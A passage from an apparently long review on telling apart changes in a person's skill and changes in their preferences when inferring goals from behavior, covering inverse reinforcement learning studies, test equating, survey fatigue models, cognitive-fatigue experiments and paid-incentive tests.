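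The assumption is therefore risky for someone who may have anhedonia, because the observer needs to consider a general loss of pleasure as one explanation. The newspaper problems may not help either, because the fee could also matter less to a depressed person. Adding a very different activity, such as singing, could make the loss of one specific ability a less likely explanation. But illness and fatigue could still lower performance in everything, and so could a lack of interest.

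### Reused questions in educational tests

Test makers have a similar problem when they compare this year's pupils with last year's. In a standard model of test answers, the Rasch model, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty:

logit P = ability_t − difficulty_t

Here P is the probability of a correct answer, and logit P is the logarithm of P/(1 − P). Adding the same number to ability and difficulty leaves P unchanged, so better results may mean more able pupils or easier questions. Asking new questions doesn't show which, because each one adds an unknown difficulty. With K questions there are K results and K + 1 unknowns, as with the games.

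Test makers therefore reuse some questions unchanged. Suppose a typical pupil had a 60% chance of answering last year's questions correctly and has a 70% chance on this year's new ones, a rise of 0.44 in log-odds. On the reused questions, the chance has risen from 60% to 65%, or by 0.21 in log-odds. If those questions are as difficult as before, ability has grown by 0.21, and the other 0.23 comes from the new questions being easier.

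The chess calculation needs another logarithm because skill and the value gap multiply, whereas ability and difficulty are already added on the log-odds scale. More importantly, test makers can keep difficulty constant by reusing a question, but giving a person the same task again doesn't keep her interest constant. The Rasch formula doesn't include interest, so a pupil who stops trying will appear less able.

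Even an unchanged test question can become easier or harder. In *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift*, Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger (1988) found that over ten years, questions on the College Board's physics test for American high school students became easier or harder relative to one another depending on their topic. They linked this to shifts in what schools emphasized in physics. If schools spend less time on a topic, students may do worse on its questions without being worse at physics overall.

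Test makers can check whether results on any reused question change differently from results on the others. This again assumes that the difficulty of most questions stays the same. If all of them become easier together, perhaps because someone leaked the test, the comparison will not reveal it, and the pupils will seem to have improved.

### Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards

An anchor task that measures only β cannot show whether someone fails to plan far enough ahead or misjudges risks. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner instead. They first trained a neural network, using tasks with known rewards, to predict a person's policy from the reward and a map of the environment. Then they kept the network fixed and searched for rewards that would make it reproduce the person's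 behavior in other tasks.

The researchers tested the method on simulated people moving through 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalized squares. Six kinds of people made no random errors. One planned perfectly, one was shortsighted, two discounted the future hyperbolically, and two misjudged the risk of slipping. Another six planned in the same ways but chose actions with softmax noise. The researchers trained the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then inferred the rewards behind another 1,000. They scored each inferred reward by planning optimally for it and calculating how much of the maximum true reward that plan earned.

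The learned planner averaged 89.5%. The same kind of network reached 79.7% when the researchers trained it to assume softmax choices, and 67.0% when they trained it to assume perfect planning. They also tried learning the planner and rewards together without any known rewards. This reached 86.4% when they started from a network trained to plan perfectly. Without that starting point it reached only 2.6%, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

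When the researchers kept the rewards the same but moved the walls, the version that earned 2.6% predicted 72% of the perfect planner's actions, compared with 62% for the version trained on known rewards. An observer who chose between the two by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with almost useless rewards.

Shah and colleagues concluded that their method's benefits were smaller than the losses from using a neural network that planned only approximately. When a person planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1% and the learned planner earned 86.9%. But their detailed results favor learning more when people make random errors. The exact calculation did better for all six kinds of people who made no such errors, while the learned planner did better for five of the six kinds who did. The learned planner also had a higher average across all twelve, at 89.5% against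 71.9%. The study did not test real people, who rarely act without random errors.

The method assumes that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may use different shortcuts in different areas of life. The method also assumes that the person's way of planning stays the same over time. If the chess player stops looking ahead as far as she used to, and a planner learned in January is used to infer her goals from her October moves, the change in her planning will look like a change in what she wants.

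The observer would then need to *recalibrate* by relearning the planner from tasks whose rewards are known at the later date. Suppose only β changes, and log skill follows a random walk with a monthly variance of 0.01. An estimate of her log skill from 200 anchor decisions at 88% accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Without another measurement, this grows to 0.20 after three months and 0.36 after a year. Recalibrating every few months would be practical for one number, but much harder for a planner that takes 7,000 complete policies to train. A more detailed planner can represent more kinds of decline, but the observer may not be able to update it quickly enough to follow them.

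### Games with known payoffs

Competitive games seem like natural anchors because their rules state the payoffs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied how professional players choose between serving to the receiver's left, right or body. If both players are choosing optimally against each other, every serving strategy the server might use should give the same chance of winning the game, because otherwise the server could win more often by switching to a better one. They rejected this prediction and calculated that most elite servers could significantly improve their chances by choosing directions differently. The extent of such mistakes is disputed, since another large analysis could not reject equal success rates for different serve directions among male professionals.

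Rawat and Rust explain that a server earns 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so researchers can treat the reward as known and use the server's choices to estimate what the server believes about each direction. Researchers also need assumptions about the form of those beliefs. Rawat and Rust's study is the source of the claim that distorted beliefs explain professionals' mistakes.

But the rules don't determine how much winning matters to a player. Chess also has official payoffs, yet the club player may have lost interest. The problem is smaller for the direction of a serve if all directions take about the same effort, because even someone who cares only slightly about winning has a reason to choose the best one. Under the softmax rule, however, a player who cares less will choose less reliably. Using serves to track a professional's skill over several seasons therefore assumes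 that winning matters equally in each season, which is doubtful for someone close to retirement.

*Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve* (2026) separated the choice of a target from the ability to hit it in an experiment with college players. It used known targets to estimate each player's execution error, then calculated where a player with that much error should aim. The players' stated targets were more aggressive than the calculated ones, but the centers of their actual serves were usually further inside the court and closer to the calculated targets.

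The study concludes that the players did not fully pursue the targets they named, but they could instead have aimed at those targets and consistently missed toward the inside. Asking players for their targets therefore did not fully separate their intentions from their skill. The spread of the serves around their own center is easier to interpret. If a player's spread grew over several months while she kept aiming at one place and trying equally hard, her control probably worsened.

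### Observing the same reward in two environments

An observer can also keep the reward the same and change the environment. This can resolve the ambiguity from reward shaping, which remains even when skill is known. In the earlier example, a player who valued the position after a sacrifice and one who liked sacrifices for their own sake would behave the same way against opponents who didn't know the defense, but differently against opponents who did. An observer who watched games against both kinds of opponent could therefore work out which reward a player had.

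Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition for when this works. In each environment, the rewards that fit a softmax planner's behavior have the form

r(s,a) = (1/β)·log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ·E[V(s')]

The reward is the same in both environments, so the two versions of this expression must be equal. Using subscripts 1 and 2 for the environments gives

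V₁(s) − γ₁·E₁[V₁(s')] − V₂(s) + γ₂·E₂[V₂(s')] = (1/β)·[log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)]

Each state-action pair gives one equation. With n states, the unknowns are the n values of V₁ and the n values of V₂. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect behavior, so at least one number must stay undetermined. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is determined up to that constant if and only if the matrix of coefficients on the left has rank 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the equations are independent.

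With 100 chess positions and two moves in each, there are 200 equations and 200 unknown values. The observer needs 199 independent equations. If the two environments are identical, only 100 are independent, and 100 numbers remain undetermined, as with one environment. Cao and colleagues had already proved an equivalent result, but their condition was difficult to check in a particular case. A computer can calculate the number of independent equations, called the rank.

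Two discount factors in the same environment can also be enough to identify the reward. An impatient person's choices depend mostly on immediate rewards, while a patient person's depend more on what follows, so comparing their choices helps to separate immediate from later rewards. Each action has a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is determined up to a constant if the differences between one reference action's table and each of the others, stacked together, have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. In practice, the observer would probably need two people with the same reward and different patience, because a change in one person's patience would itself be a change in her planner.

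Some rewards cannot be inferred from behavior, however many environments the observer uses. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that changes on its own, such as the weather. If the player enjoys every game more when it rains, the extra enjoyment doesn't affect which move she chooses, because no move affects the rain. The date also changes on its own, so an observer of her moves cannot tell whether all her games, won or lost, have become more enjoyable by the same amount.

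### Why both observations must be close together

These results assume that the observer knows β and that both β and the reward stay the same across observations. If β is unknown but constant, the equations determine only the product of β and the reward. If β or the reward changes between observations, there is a further problem, which a small example can show.

Suppose a person moves between two rooms and repeatedly decides whether to stay or switch. In one building the door always opens, and in another it sticks half the time. If we add the log-odds of staying in the two rooms, the values of being in each room cancel, because one room's advantage is the other's disadvantage. This leaves β times the sum of the immediate rewards for staying rather than switching, so the total should be the same in both buildings.

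If the total is 1.0 in the first building and 0.5 in the second, something changed between the visits. Her skill may have halved, or all her rewards may have halved. A check like this is available in general, because two or more actions give at least 2n equations, of which at most 2n − 1 are independent. It can detect that the assumptions failed, but it cannot distinguish a change in skill from an equal change in reward strength.

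Both observations must therefore fall within a period when neither skill nor reward changes much. Suppose the logarithm of their product follows a random walk with a monthly variance of 0.02. The standard deviation of the change is then about 0.07 over a week and 0.42 over nine months. The observer should therefore watch the player against both kinds of opponent in the same week, rather than one in January and the other in October. Watching both in January and again in October would show whether her relative rewards had changed, without the ambiguity from shaping. To learn whether her skill had changed, the observer would still need an anchor task at both dates.

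### Choosing which environments to observe

An observer who needs fewer observations to learn a reward can finish before the person changes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing the most useful environments. The observer first watches the person in each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. The observer then repeatedly calculates which environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain, watches the person there and updates the estimate. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial phase, the loss from acting on the estimated reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of observations, however many environments are available.

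They tested the method on simulated softmax planners. In one test, they generated 100 random mazes with the same three goals. A version of the method that skipped the initial phase was as accurate after 20 recorded trips as taking the mazes in turn was after 100. If a person completed one maze a day, her skill and goals would have to stay the same for 20 days instead of 100. But choosing among environments made almost no difference when they all revealed the same information about the reward.

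The method often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A softmax planner in such a maze wanders at random if no reachable square is better than another. The wandering shows the observer that the person has no preference among those squares, which a successful trip to a goal might not reveal.

Villin and colleagues assume that β is known. If the assumed value is wrong, their method learns a rescaled reward. Their upper limit on the resulting loss grows with the square of the relative error in β, so it is 25 times larger for an error of 50% than for one of 10%. Even a rough anchor task could therefore prevent most of the loss. More trips through the mazes would not help, because they would only make the estimate of the wrongly scaled reward more precise.

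## Assumptions about fatigue, practice and recovery

An observer with no anchor task may still know how skill usually changes. People make more mistakes as they tire and fewer as they practice, and they recover after a rest. If the observer assumes that fatigue, practice and rest affect only skill, the person's tastes can serve as the anchor. Under this assumption her tastes stay the same, so any change in how consistently she follows them must come from skill. Economists have long used this assumption to analyze surveys, and several experiments have tested parts of it.

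### Surveys in which only skill changes

In a *choice experiment*, people answer a series of hypothetical questions, such as which of two meals they would rather eat. They may answer more carelessly as they tire. The *heteroscedastic logit* allows for this by giving each question its own amount of noise, σ_t, while the values of the options stay fixed:

log[π_t(a)/π_t(b)] = (u(a) − u(b)) / σ_t

Since σ_t equals 1/β_t, this is the softmax model with a changing β and a constant reward. If the log-odds for the same two meals fall from 2.0 to 1.0, the estimated σ doubles, because a constant reward rules out a loss of interest in the difference between the meals.

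The standard version uses the same σ_t for everyone, as though all respondents tired at the same moment. Castelein and colleagues let people differ by using a *hidden Markov model*, in which each respondent passes through a few hidden phases. These phases are like the intentions of the mice in the maze, except that they differ in σ instead of reward. One phase must have a fixed σ, usually 1, to set the unit for the respondent's tastes. The σ of any other phase then measures how much weaker the same tastes appear there.

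Castelein and colleagues tested a version with three phases. In the first, respondents are still learning and choose at random (σ is infinite). In the second, they follow their tastes (σ is 1), and in the third, they are tired and choose at random again. They can only stay in a phase or move to the next. The researchers simulated 1,000 people answering 15 questions each, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives the average estimate of a taste whose true strength was 1.00.

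| Simulated behavior | Ordinary logit | Heteroscedastic logit, same σ_t for everyone | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people choose at random while learning or tired | 0.76 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Nobody changes | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.02 |

The ordinary logit underestimates tastes in the first row because it treats random answers as evidence of weak preferences. The heteroscedastic logit overestimates them in the second row because it uses the question with the least estimated noise as its baseline, and the lowest of 15 uncertain estimates is usually too low. When the simulated people went through more phases than the model allowed, all three methods underestimated tastes, though the hidden Markov model did so the least. But the simulated tastes never changed, so these tests could not show how the methods perform when tastes change.

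Castelein and colleagues then applied the model to a Dutch survey in which people answered 18 questions about pairs of meals that differed in price, taste, cooking time and healthiness. Among the 1,206 respondents who saw a simple health rating, an estimated 17.4% started in the learning phase and stayed there for about five questions on average. Only 1.2% chose at random throughout. At each question, 0.3% of the attentive respondents became tired, and by the last question 5.2% of all respondents were in the tired phase. The model fit better than the heteroscedastic logit despite having 13 fewer parameters.

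Two other groups saw calories, fat and salt instead of a health rating, and one of these groups was also told what levels were healthy. In that group, 22% of people started in the learning phase, compared with 27% in the group without the explanation. This supports the idea that the first phase measures difficulty with the questions, since a larger share started in it when the information was harder to use.

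The assumption about fatigue mainly affected how strong all the tastes appeared and hardly changed their strength relative to one another. In the ordinary logit, having a healthy meal instead of an unhealthy one mattered 2.31 times as much as paying €2 instead of €10. In the hidden Markov model, the ratio was 2.33.

A respondent in the third phase may be too tired to compare meals, or too bored to care which box she ticks. The analyst of a food survey can ignore this difference, because either way her answers are poor evidence about food. The difference matters for the chess player, because the observer also wants to know how interested she is in the game.

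### Does fatigue leave tastes alone?

Much of the concern about tired respondents goes back to a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which people answered 13 questions on average and their β fell significantly as they went on. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) re-examined the issue in *Not bored yet*, using five travel surveys from several countries, with 8 to 16 questions per person. Each respondent saw the questions in a random order, so hard questions could not pile up at the end and look like fatigue.

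The researchers first let β differ from question to question while holding relative tastes fixed. They found no clear downward trend in any survey. In one group of drivers from Atlanta, β was 23% higher at the eighth question than at the first, which suggests learning. Hess and colleagues suggest that boredom may explain the earlier result, because Bradley and Daly had built all of a respondent's questions from the same nine options.

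Some people can tire even when the average shows no trend. In the Dutch food survey, the estimates imply that about 19% of respondents answered the first question at random, almost all because they were still learning. By the last question, nearly all of the learners had finished learning, and about 6% of respondents answered at random, mostly from fatigue. Average consistency therefore rose even though some people tired.

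One of the surveys did show a sharp drop among Danish travelers who were not commuting, whose estimated β at the second question was only 35% of its value at the first. Hess and colleagues traced the drop to a strong tendency to pick the option on the left, which faded after the first question. Xing calls such a tendency a default. Because only β could change in the model, the loss of this default looked like a loss of skill.

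If only β changed during a survey, the coefficients on time, cost and everything else would grow or shrink by the same factor. To check this, the researchers fitted a separate model to each question. In eight of the nine groups of respondents, the separate models fit better than a model in which only β varied. Most of the extra variation looked random, but there were some trends. In a survey about rail travel, people's sensitivity to time, cost and safety increased by different amounts as the survey went on.

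So the assumption of fixed tastes is not quite right even within one sitting. But the coefficients can change without a change in what people want. The economist Charles Plott proposed the *discovered preference hypothesis*, that people have stable preferences but need practice to find out what they are. On this view, the reward stays the same and the planner improves, so later answers are closer to what the person wanted all along.

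Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, let tastes change for some people and noise change for others. They asked 624 people in Ireland and Northern Ireland 16 questions about paying to save rare fish in a lake. Their model sorts respondents into seven groups, one of which never changes. In three groups tastes differ in the early questions, the late ones or both, and in the other three β differs in the same ways. An estimated 66% of respondents were stable, and the rest divided about equally between those whose tastes changed and those whose β changed.

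The results depended heavily on what the researchers allowed to vary. When they assumed that everyone followed the same pattern, β appeared to fall by 12% in the last four questions, which is consistent with fatigue. When they let people follow different patterns, the respondents whose β changed were far more consistent in the first eight questions than in the next four. The estimated value of saving one species also rose, from about €25 for a typical respondent to about €40. Hess and colleagues had found almost no effect on such valuations, but they had allowed only β to vary in that comparison.

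Campbell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an apparent change in noise may instead be a proportional change in all tastes. The roughly 17% of people whose β changed may therefore include some who stopped caring about the fish. None of the seven groups covers people whose tastes and β both changed, which is the hardest case for an observer.

Studies disagree about learning and fatigue effects in surveys. Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014), in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*, attribute a significant part of the disagreement to modeling. The estimated size of these effects depends on how a study accounts for unobserved differences in people's tastes and in how noisy their answers are.

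Longer records make changes in relative tastes easier to see. Gajderowicz and Grotkowska (2019), in *Polarization of Tastes*, asked Polish students and recent graduates to rank job offers in nine sessions of 16 questions each, and 643 people answered all 144. To remove β, they divided the other coefficients by the coefficient on wages, which expresses every feature of a job in money. The money value of a secure contract gradually fell over the sessions, mainly because people gave increasing weight to wages. Valuations usually differed significantly between sessions, but usually not between consecutive questions.

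A change in β cannot explain this drift. Gajderowicz and Grotkowska conclude that people formed their preferences as they answered. But the average time per question also fell, from 71 seconds at the start to 28 at the end, so respondents may instead have learned to save effort by looking mainly at the wage. That shortcut would change the planner, even though it also changes the estimated relative rewards.

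### What a day of mental work does to choices

Surveys last minutes, so any fatigue they cause may be mild. Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the impact of daylong cognitive work on economic decisions*, kept 58 adults working for more than six hours, divided into three groups. One group did demanding tasks, such as deciding whether each letter on a screen matched the one shown three letters earlier. Another did easy versions of the same tasks, and the third spent most of the day reading or playing video games. About once a minute during the tasks, participants also chose between a sum of money now and a larger sum later. The researchers had adjusted the sums so that each person would start the day choosing the immediate money about half the time.

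People who did the demanding tasks chose immediate money more often as the day went on, while the other two groups hardly changed. The difference between the demanding group and the others was modest (p = 0.039 on a one-tailed test). Accuracy on the demanding tasks stayed near 95%, so an observer watching only the work would have seen almost no fatigue.

A lower β could not have caused this shift. An indifferent person's log-odds are zero, and they remain zero at any β, so tiredness that only added noise would have left her choosing the immediate money half the time.

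*A neuro-metabolic account of why daylong cognitive work alters the control of economic decisions* (Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues, 2022) reports a second experiment by the same research group, which looked more closely at what had changed. The researchers gave 24 people demanding tasks and 16 people easy ones for six and a quarter hours. Participants chose between a small reward with a light burden and €50 with a heavier one. The burden could be a delay, a further half hour of mental work, half an hour of cycling, or a risk of getting nothing. For each person and session, the researchers estimated how steeply the burden reduced the value of a reward, how consistent the choices were (β), and a general bias toward the less burdensome option.

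Over the day, only the bias changed differently in the two groups. It grew in the people who did demanding work, for delays and both kinds of effort but not for risk. The estimated β did not fall more in one group than in the other (p = 0.63). In this experiment, fatigue therefore shifted the balance between the options without detectably reducing consistency, the opposite of what the heteroscedastic logit assumes.

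Whether this is a loss of skill or a change in reward depends partly on the choice. Half an hour of cycling is probably more unpleasant for a tired person, so turning it down may be a sound decision based on a changed reward. Waiting for a bank transfer takes no effort, and being tired now hardly makes the money less useful next month, so it is more natural to suspect a lapse when she refuses to wait. Wiehler and colleagues suggest that both choices could arise because self-control takes more effort after a day of hard work. But, as with impatience, an observer could count this extra effort as part of either the reward or the planner. An assistant would respect her evening choices if it counted the effort as part of her reward, but would ask her again in the morning if it counted it as part of the planner.

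Measurements of the body also don't show whether fatigue changes people's goals or their ability to pursue them. The tired participants' pupils widened less while they were choosing, a sign that they put less effort into the decision. They did not choose any faster, though, and the bias also appeared when the option with less effort or a shorter wait was no easier to evaluate. At the end of the day, people who had done demanding work had more glutamate, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, in a part of the brain involved in self-control than people who had done easier work. Wiehler and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, and the difference came mainly from a decline in the group with easier work. Even a perfect chemical measure of fatigue would show only that someone was tired, not what the tiredness had changed.

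Other experiments find effects that look more like a loss of skill. *Extended Cognitive Load Induces Fast Neural Responses Leading to Commission Errors* (2025) tested 25 people on a task that required them to press a button for some signals and hold back for others. It links long periods of demanding work to pressing when they should have held back. Participants reported less motivation afterward, but the drop was no larger after demanding tasks than after easy ones, which counts slightly against lost interest as the cause. This evidence is weak because in the experiment by Wiehler and colleagues, both groups reported equal fatigue even though their choices diverged.

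Mullette-Gillman, Leong and Kurnianingsih (2015), in *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies*, compared people who did 60 to 90 minutes of taxing mental work with people who watched relaxing videos. They concluded that fatigue makes both preferences and ways of choosing less stable. An observer who assumes that preferences are fixed will mistake their fluctuation from one choice to the next for a lower β. Fatigue can therefore produce at least two patterns, extra noise and a shift toward easier options, and an observer who allows for only one will misread the other.

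### Learning from someone who is learning

Practice lets the observer assume the opposite, that later behavior is better than earlier behavior. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* describes two methods from 2019 that use a learner's progress to infer a fixed reward. Jacq and colleagues assume that a learner's later actions have higher Q-values than her earlier ones, and they infer the reward from these comparisons. Chan and colleagues study a person who repeatedly chooses among options, like slot machines, without knowing at first how much she will enjoy each one.

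For a single choice between a and b, it is easy to see how improvement reveals the reward. If the person chooses a with probability π, the average value of her choice is π·u(a) + (1 − π)·u(b). When π changes by Δπ, the average changes by

Δπ · (u(a) − u(b))

If she is improving, this product is positive, so the option she chooses more often over time must be the better one. The observer doesn't need to know her β at either date.

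A learner's choices can even reveal preferences that an expert's would not. In an example from *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, a person presses one of two buttons and receives an apple or a banana. Suppose that each button gives each fruit half the time. An expert knows that the buttons are equivalent and presses them at random, which reveals nothing about her taste in fruit. A beginner presses the first button, gets an apple and concludes that this button gives apples. If the fruit she likes is worth 1 to her, the other is worth −1 and her β is 2, she will press that button again 88% of the time if she prefers apples and 12% of the time if she prefers bananas.

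The same effect can remove the ambiguity that reward shaping creates, because a beginner reacts to each payoff as it arrives. The paper tested this with four rewards that would all make an expert behave identically. After 500 recorded attempts by a simulated learner with a β of 5, the observer was almost certain which reward was true, whereas 500 attempts by an expert did not help the observer tell the rewards apart.

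The observer has to know that the person is learning. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, an observer with no information would give the true reward a probability of 4%. An observer who treated a learner as an expert, or an expert as a learner, did only very slightly better than that after 181 attempts. Treating a learner as an expert did the most harm at the beginning, when the learner's behavior was furthest from an expert's. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers start recording. If the observer knew that the person was learning but had some details of the learning process wrong, the results were still good in most cases.

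The simulated learners all had fixed goals. If a learner's goal changes as well as her skill, an observer who assumes she is improving can be confidently wrong. Suppose the person with the two buttons loves apples, gets one, and then wants a banana for variety. She has no reason to press the first button again, and if she tries the other one, the observer will count this as evidence that she preferred bananas from the start.

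The error is worse for the chess player. Her share of stronger moves fell from 88% in January to 73% in October, so Δπ is −0.15. If she were improving, the product would have to be positive, so u(a) − u(b) would have to be negative. An observer who relied only on this comparison would conclude that the stronger move had always been worse for her and that she was gradually learning to avoid it. That would be wrong if her skill had declined. It would also be wrong if she had wanted to win in January but was playing for fun by October, because the method fits a single reward to both months.

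### Recovery after a rest

Rest reverses fatigue, but not most other changes in skill. Wiehler and colleagues note that after four or five hours, even professional chess players start to make mistakes they would not make when fresh. An observer who knows when the club player rested can use the recovery to tell fatigue from slower changes.

Suppose the observer records one long session in January and another in October, and compares her play at the beginning and end of each.

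| Session | Log-odds when rested | Log-odds at the end | End divided by rested |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.0 (stronger move 88% of the time) | 1.2 (77%) | 0.6 |
| October | 1.0 (73%) | 0.6 (65%) | 0.6 |

Write Δ for the value gap between the two moves and f for the effect of fatigue, which is 1 when she is rested. The log-odds are then β·f·Δ, where β is her rested skill. If β and Δ stay the same during a session, dividing the last log-odds by the first cancels both and leaves f. Fatigue multiplied her skill by 0.6 in both months, so she tires no faster in October than she did in January. (The percentages could mislead an observer here, because they fall by 11 points in January and only about 8 in October.)

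The comparison also shows that tiredness within a session did not cause the decline between sessions, because her rested log-odds fell from 2.0 to 1.0. That fall equals the change in β times the change in Δ and does not depend on the fatigue factor. At least three explanations fit all four measurements.

| Account of the change since January | Rested β in October (January = 1) | β at the end of the October session | Value gap in October |
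|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting decline in skill | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Less interest in winning | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Some of each | 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.25 |

Assumptions about fatigue therefore let an observer separate tiredness from slow change, but not a lasting decline in skill from a change of goals. To separate those two, the observer would have to assume that either her rested skill or her interest had stayed the same. A hidden Markov model like the one for the food survey treats her interest as constant. If σ were set to 1 for her rested play in January, the model's estimates would be 1.67 for the end of that session, 2 for her rested play in October and 3.33 for the end of the October session. October would appear as a noisier phase, whatever had happened to her interest.

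Dividing by f also depends on an assumption, because boredom could have reduced the value gap during each session by the same factor of 0.6. Hess and colleagues say that fatigue and boredom cannot be told apart in practice and use "fatigue" for both.

One night's sleep may not be enough to restore the player. *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice* (Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2021) found two hidden states of fatigue that fluctuate on different timescales, both of which make people less willing to work for rewards. If some of the player's fatigue had built up over weeks, she might begin the October session tired, and the observer would mistake this for a lasting change. Testing her again after a long vacation would help to check this. If her log-odds were still 1.0, accumulated fatigue would be an unlikely explanation. If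 they returned to 2.0, she might have recovered her skill, but she might also have missed the game and started to care about it again.

Measuring the fatigue factor requires observing many decisions. With 200 decisions at the start of the October session and 200 at the end, the 95% range for the factor is about 0.34 to 1.07, so the observer could not be sure that she had tired. The range for January would be about 0.42 to 0.85. An observer would need several sessions in each month to establish that the two factors were similar.

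Knowing how much she practiced between the sessions could narrow the possibilities. If she had played every week and the observer assumed that practice never makes anyone worse, her rested β in October would be at least 1. Her value gap would then be at most 1.0, so her interest would have fallen by at least half. These bounds could fail if illness or age had lowered her skill despite the practice. If she had practiced less, the observer would need to know why, because a player who loses interest tends to stop practicing. Her loss of interest would then have lowered her skill, and both changes would have contributed to the fall in her log-odds.

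## Changing the stakes and other tests

An observer who can intervene doesn't have to wait to see how rest or practice affects the chess player. The observer can pay her for good moves and measure how her play responds. If a dollar matters to her as much in October as it did in January, her response shows whether her skill has changed.

### The stakes test

Suppose the observer tells her which of the two moves is stronger and offers λ dollars for playing it. Each dollar is worth k to her, and g_t is the value gap at date t without a prize. The prize widens the gap to g_t + λk, so under the softmax rule

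log-odds = β_t·(g_t + λk) = β_t·g_t + (β_t·k)·λ

This is a straight line in λ, so two prize sizes, one of which can be zero, are enough to determine it. The intercept, β_t·g_t, is her log-odds without a prize, and the slope, β_t·k, is how much each dollar adds to them. Dividing the intercept by the slope cancels β_t and leaves g_t/k, the value gap in dollars. If k stays the same, dividing October's slope by January's cancels k and leaves the proportional change in skill. The level of skill is still known only up to a choice of unit.

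In January her log-odds are 2.0 without a prize and 3.0 with a prize of $1. The table shows three possible results for October.

| Result | No prize | $1 prize | Slope | Value gap | Skill (January = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.0 (88%) | 3.0 (95%) | 1.0 | $2.00 | 1 |
| October, weaker interest | 1.0 (73%) | 2.0 (88%) | 1.0 | $1.00 | 1 |
| October, weaker skill | 1.0 (73%) | 1.5 (82%) | 0.5 | $2.00 | 0.5 |
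| October, some of each | 1.0 (73%) | 1.75 (85%) | 0.75 | $1.33 | 0.75 |

Her unpaid play is identical in all three October rows, and only the paid games differ. The prize serves the same purpose as an anchor task, but it applies to the moves the observer cares about, so the observer doesn't have to assume that her skill at some other task changed along with her skill in games.

The test needs a lot of data. With 200 decisions at each prize level, the January slope of 1.0 would have a 95% range from about 0.2 to 1.8. For an 80% chance of detecting that her skill had halved, the observer would need about 1,400 paid and 1,400 unpaid decisions in each month. Log-odds are hard to measure when someone almost always makes the same choice, so paying for the weaker move is more efficient. A $2 prize for that move would lead her to choose it half the time in January, and the observer could then measure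 the slope equally well with about a ninth as many decisions.

The formula also requires her to know which move earns the prize. If the observer promised money for "the better move" without saying which it was, and her errors came from not seeing which was better, she would choose as before unless she concentrated harder.

### When money or effort changes

If the value of a dollar can change too, the slope is β_t·k_t, and a smaller slope doesn't necessarily mean less skill. For example, if the player's skill is unchanged but chess and money both matter half as much to her in October, her log-odds are 1.0 without a prize and 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 with one, exactly as if her skill had halved. The estimated value gap is still correct at $2, because the ratio g_t/k_t doesn't depend on her skill. The stakes test can therefore show that she has lost interest in chess relative to money, but a general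 loss of motivation, as in depression, would look like a loss of skill.

The value of a prize also depends on how and when the observer gives it. Levitt, List and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, found that rewards substantially raised students' test scores when given immediately, and that non-financial rewards worked less well with older students than with younger ones. An observer who offered a trophy every year while a child grew up might mistake a fading interest in trophies for a decline in ability.

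The other danger is that the prize changes β. Suppose in October the player still values the stronger move at $2 but plays carelessly, with a β of 0.5. The $1 prize makes her concentrate, which raises β to 0.67. Her log-odds are 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 without the prize and 0.67 × 3 = 2.0 with it. These are the figures in the "weaker interest" row, so the observer would report that her skill was unchanged and her interest had halved.

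Comparing two prizes, instead of a prize and no prize, can help. If any payment is enough to make her concentrate, β is the same for both prizes and the line between them has the right slope. In this example, a $2 prize would give log-odds of 2.67, whereas a player who had really lost interest would reach 3.0. These correspond to choosing the stronger move 93.5% and 95.3% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect. *The Importance of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation for Measuring IQ* (2013), a laboratory study, gives some support to the idea that effort works this way. It found that payment made people spend more time on test questions and perform better, and that being paid at all seemed to matter more than the amount.

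### Paying people to take a test

Schoolchildren often take tests that have no consequences for them, so researchers have tried paying them to do well. *Measuring Success in Education* (Gneezy, List and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment in two American and four Shanghai high schools. Students had 25 minutes to answer 25 mathematics questions from past rounds of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Just before starting, some American students received an envelope of 25 one-dollar bills and learned that they would lose a dollar for every question they didn't answer correctly. The researchers used the price of a Big Mac to set a similar sum for the Shanghai students. Because the offer came as a surprise, it could not affect how much anyone had studied.

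An earlier version, Gneezy, List and colleagues (2017), gives detailed results for 447 American students and the first 280 in Shanghai. Payment raised American scores by 1.36 to 1.59 questions, depending on the statistical controls. In Shanghai it raised them by 0.22 to 0.25, which was not statistically significant. Payment also increased the share of questions Americans attempted in the second half of the test by about 10 percentage points. Paid Americans got a larger share of their attempted questions right, so they weren't merely guessing.

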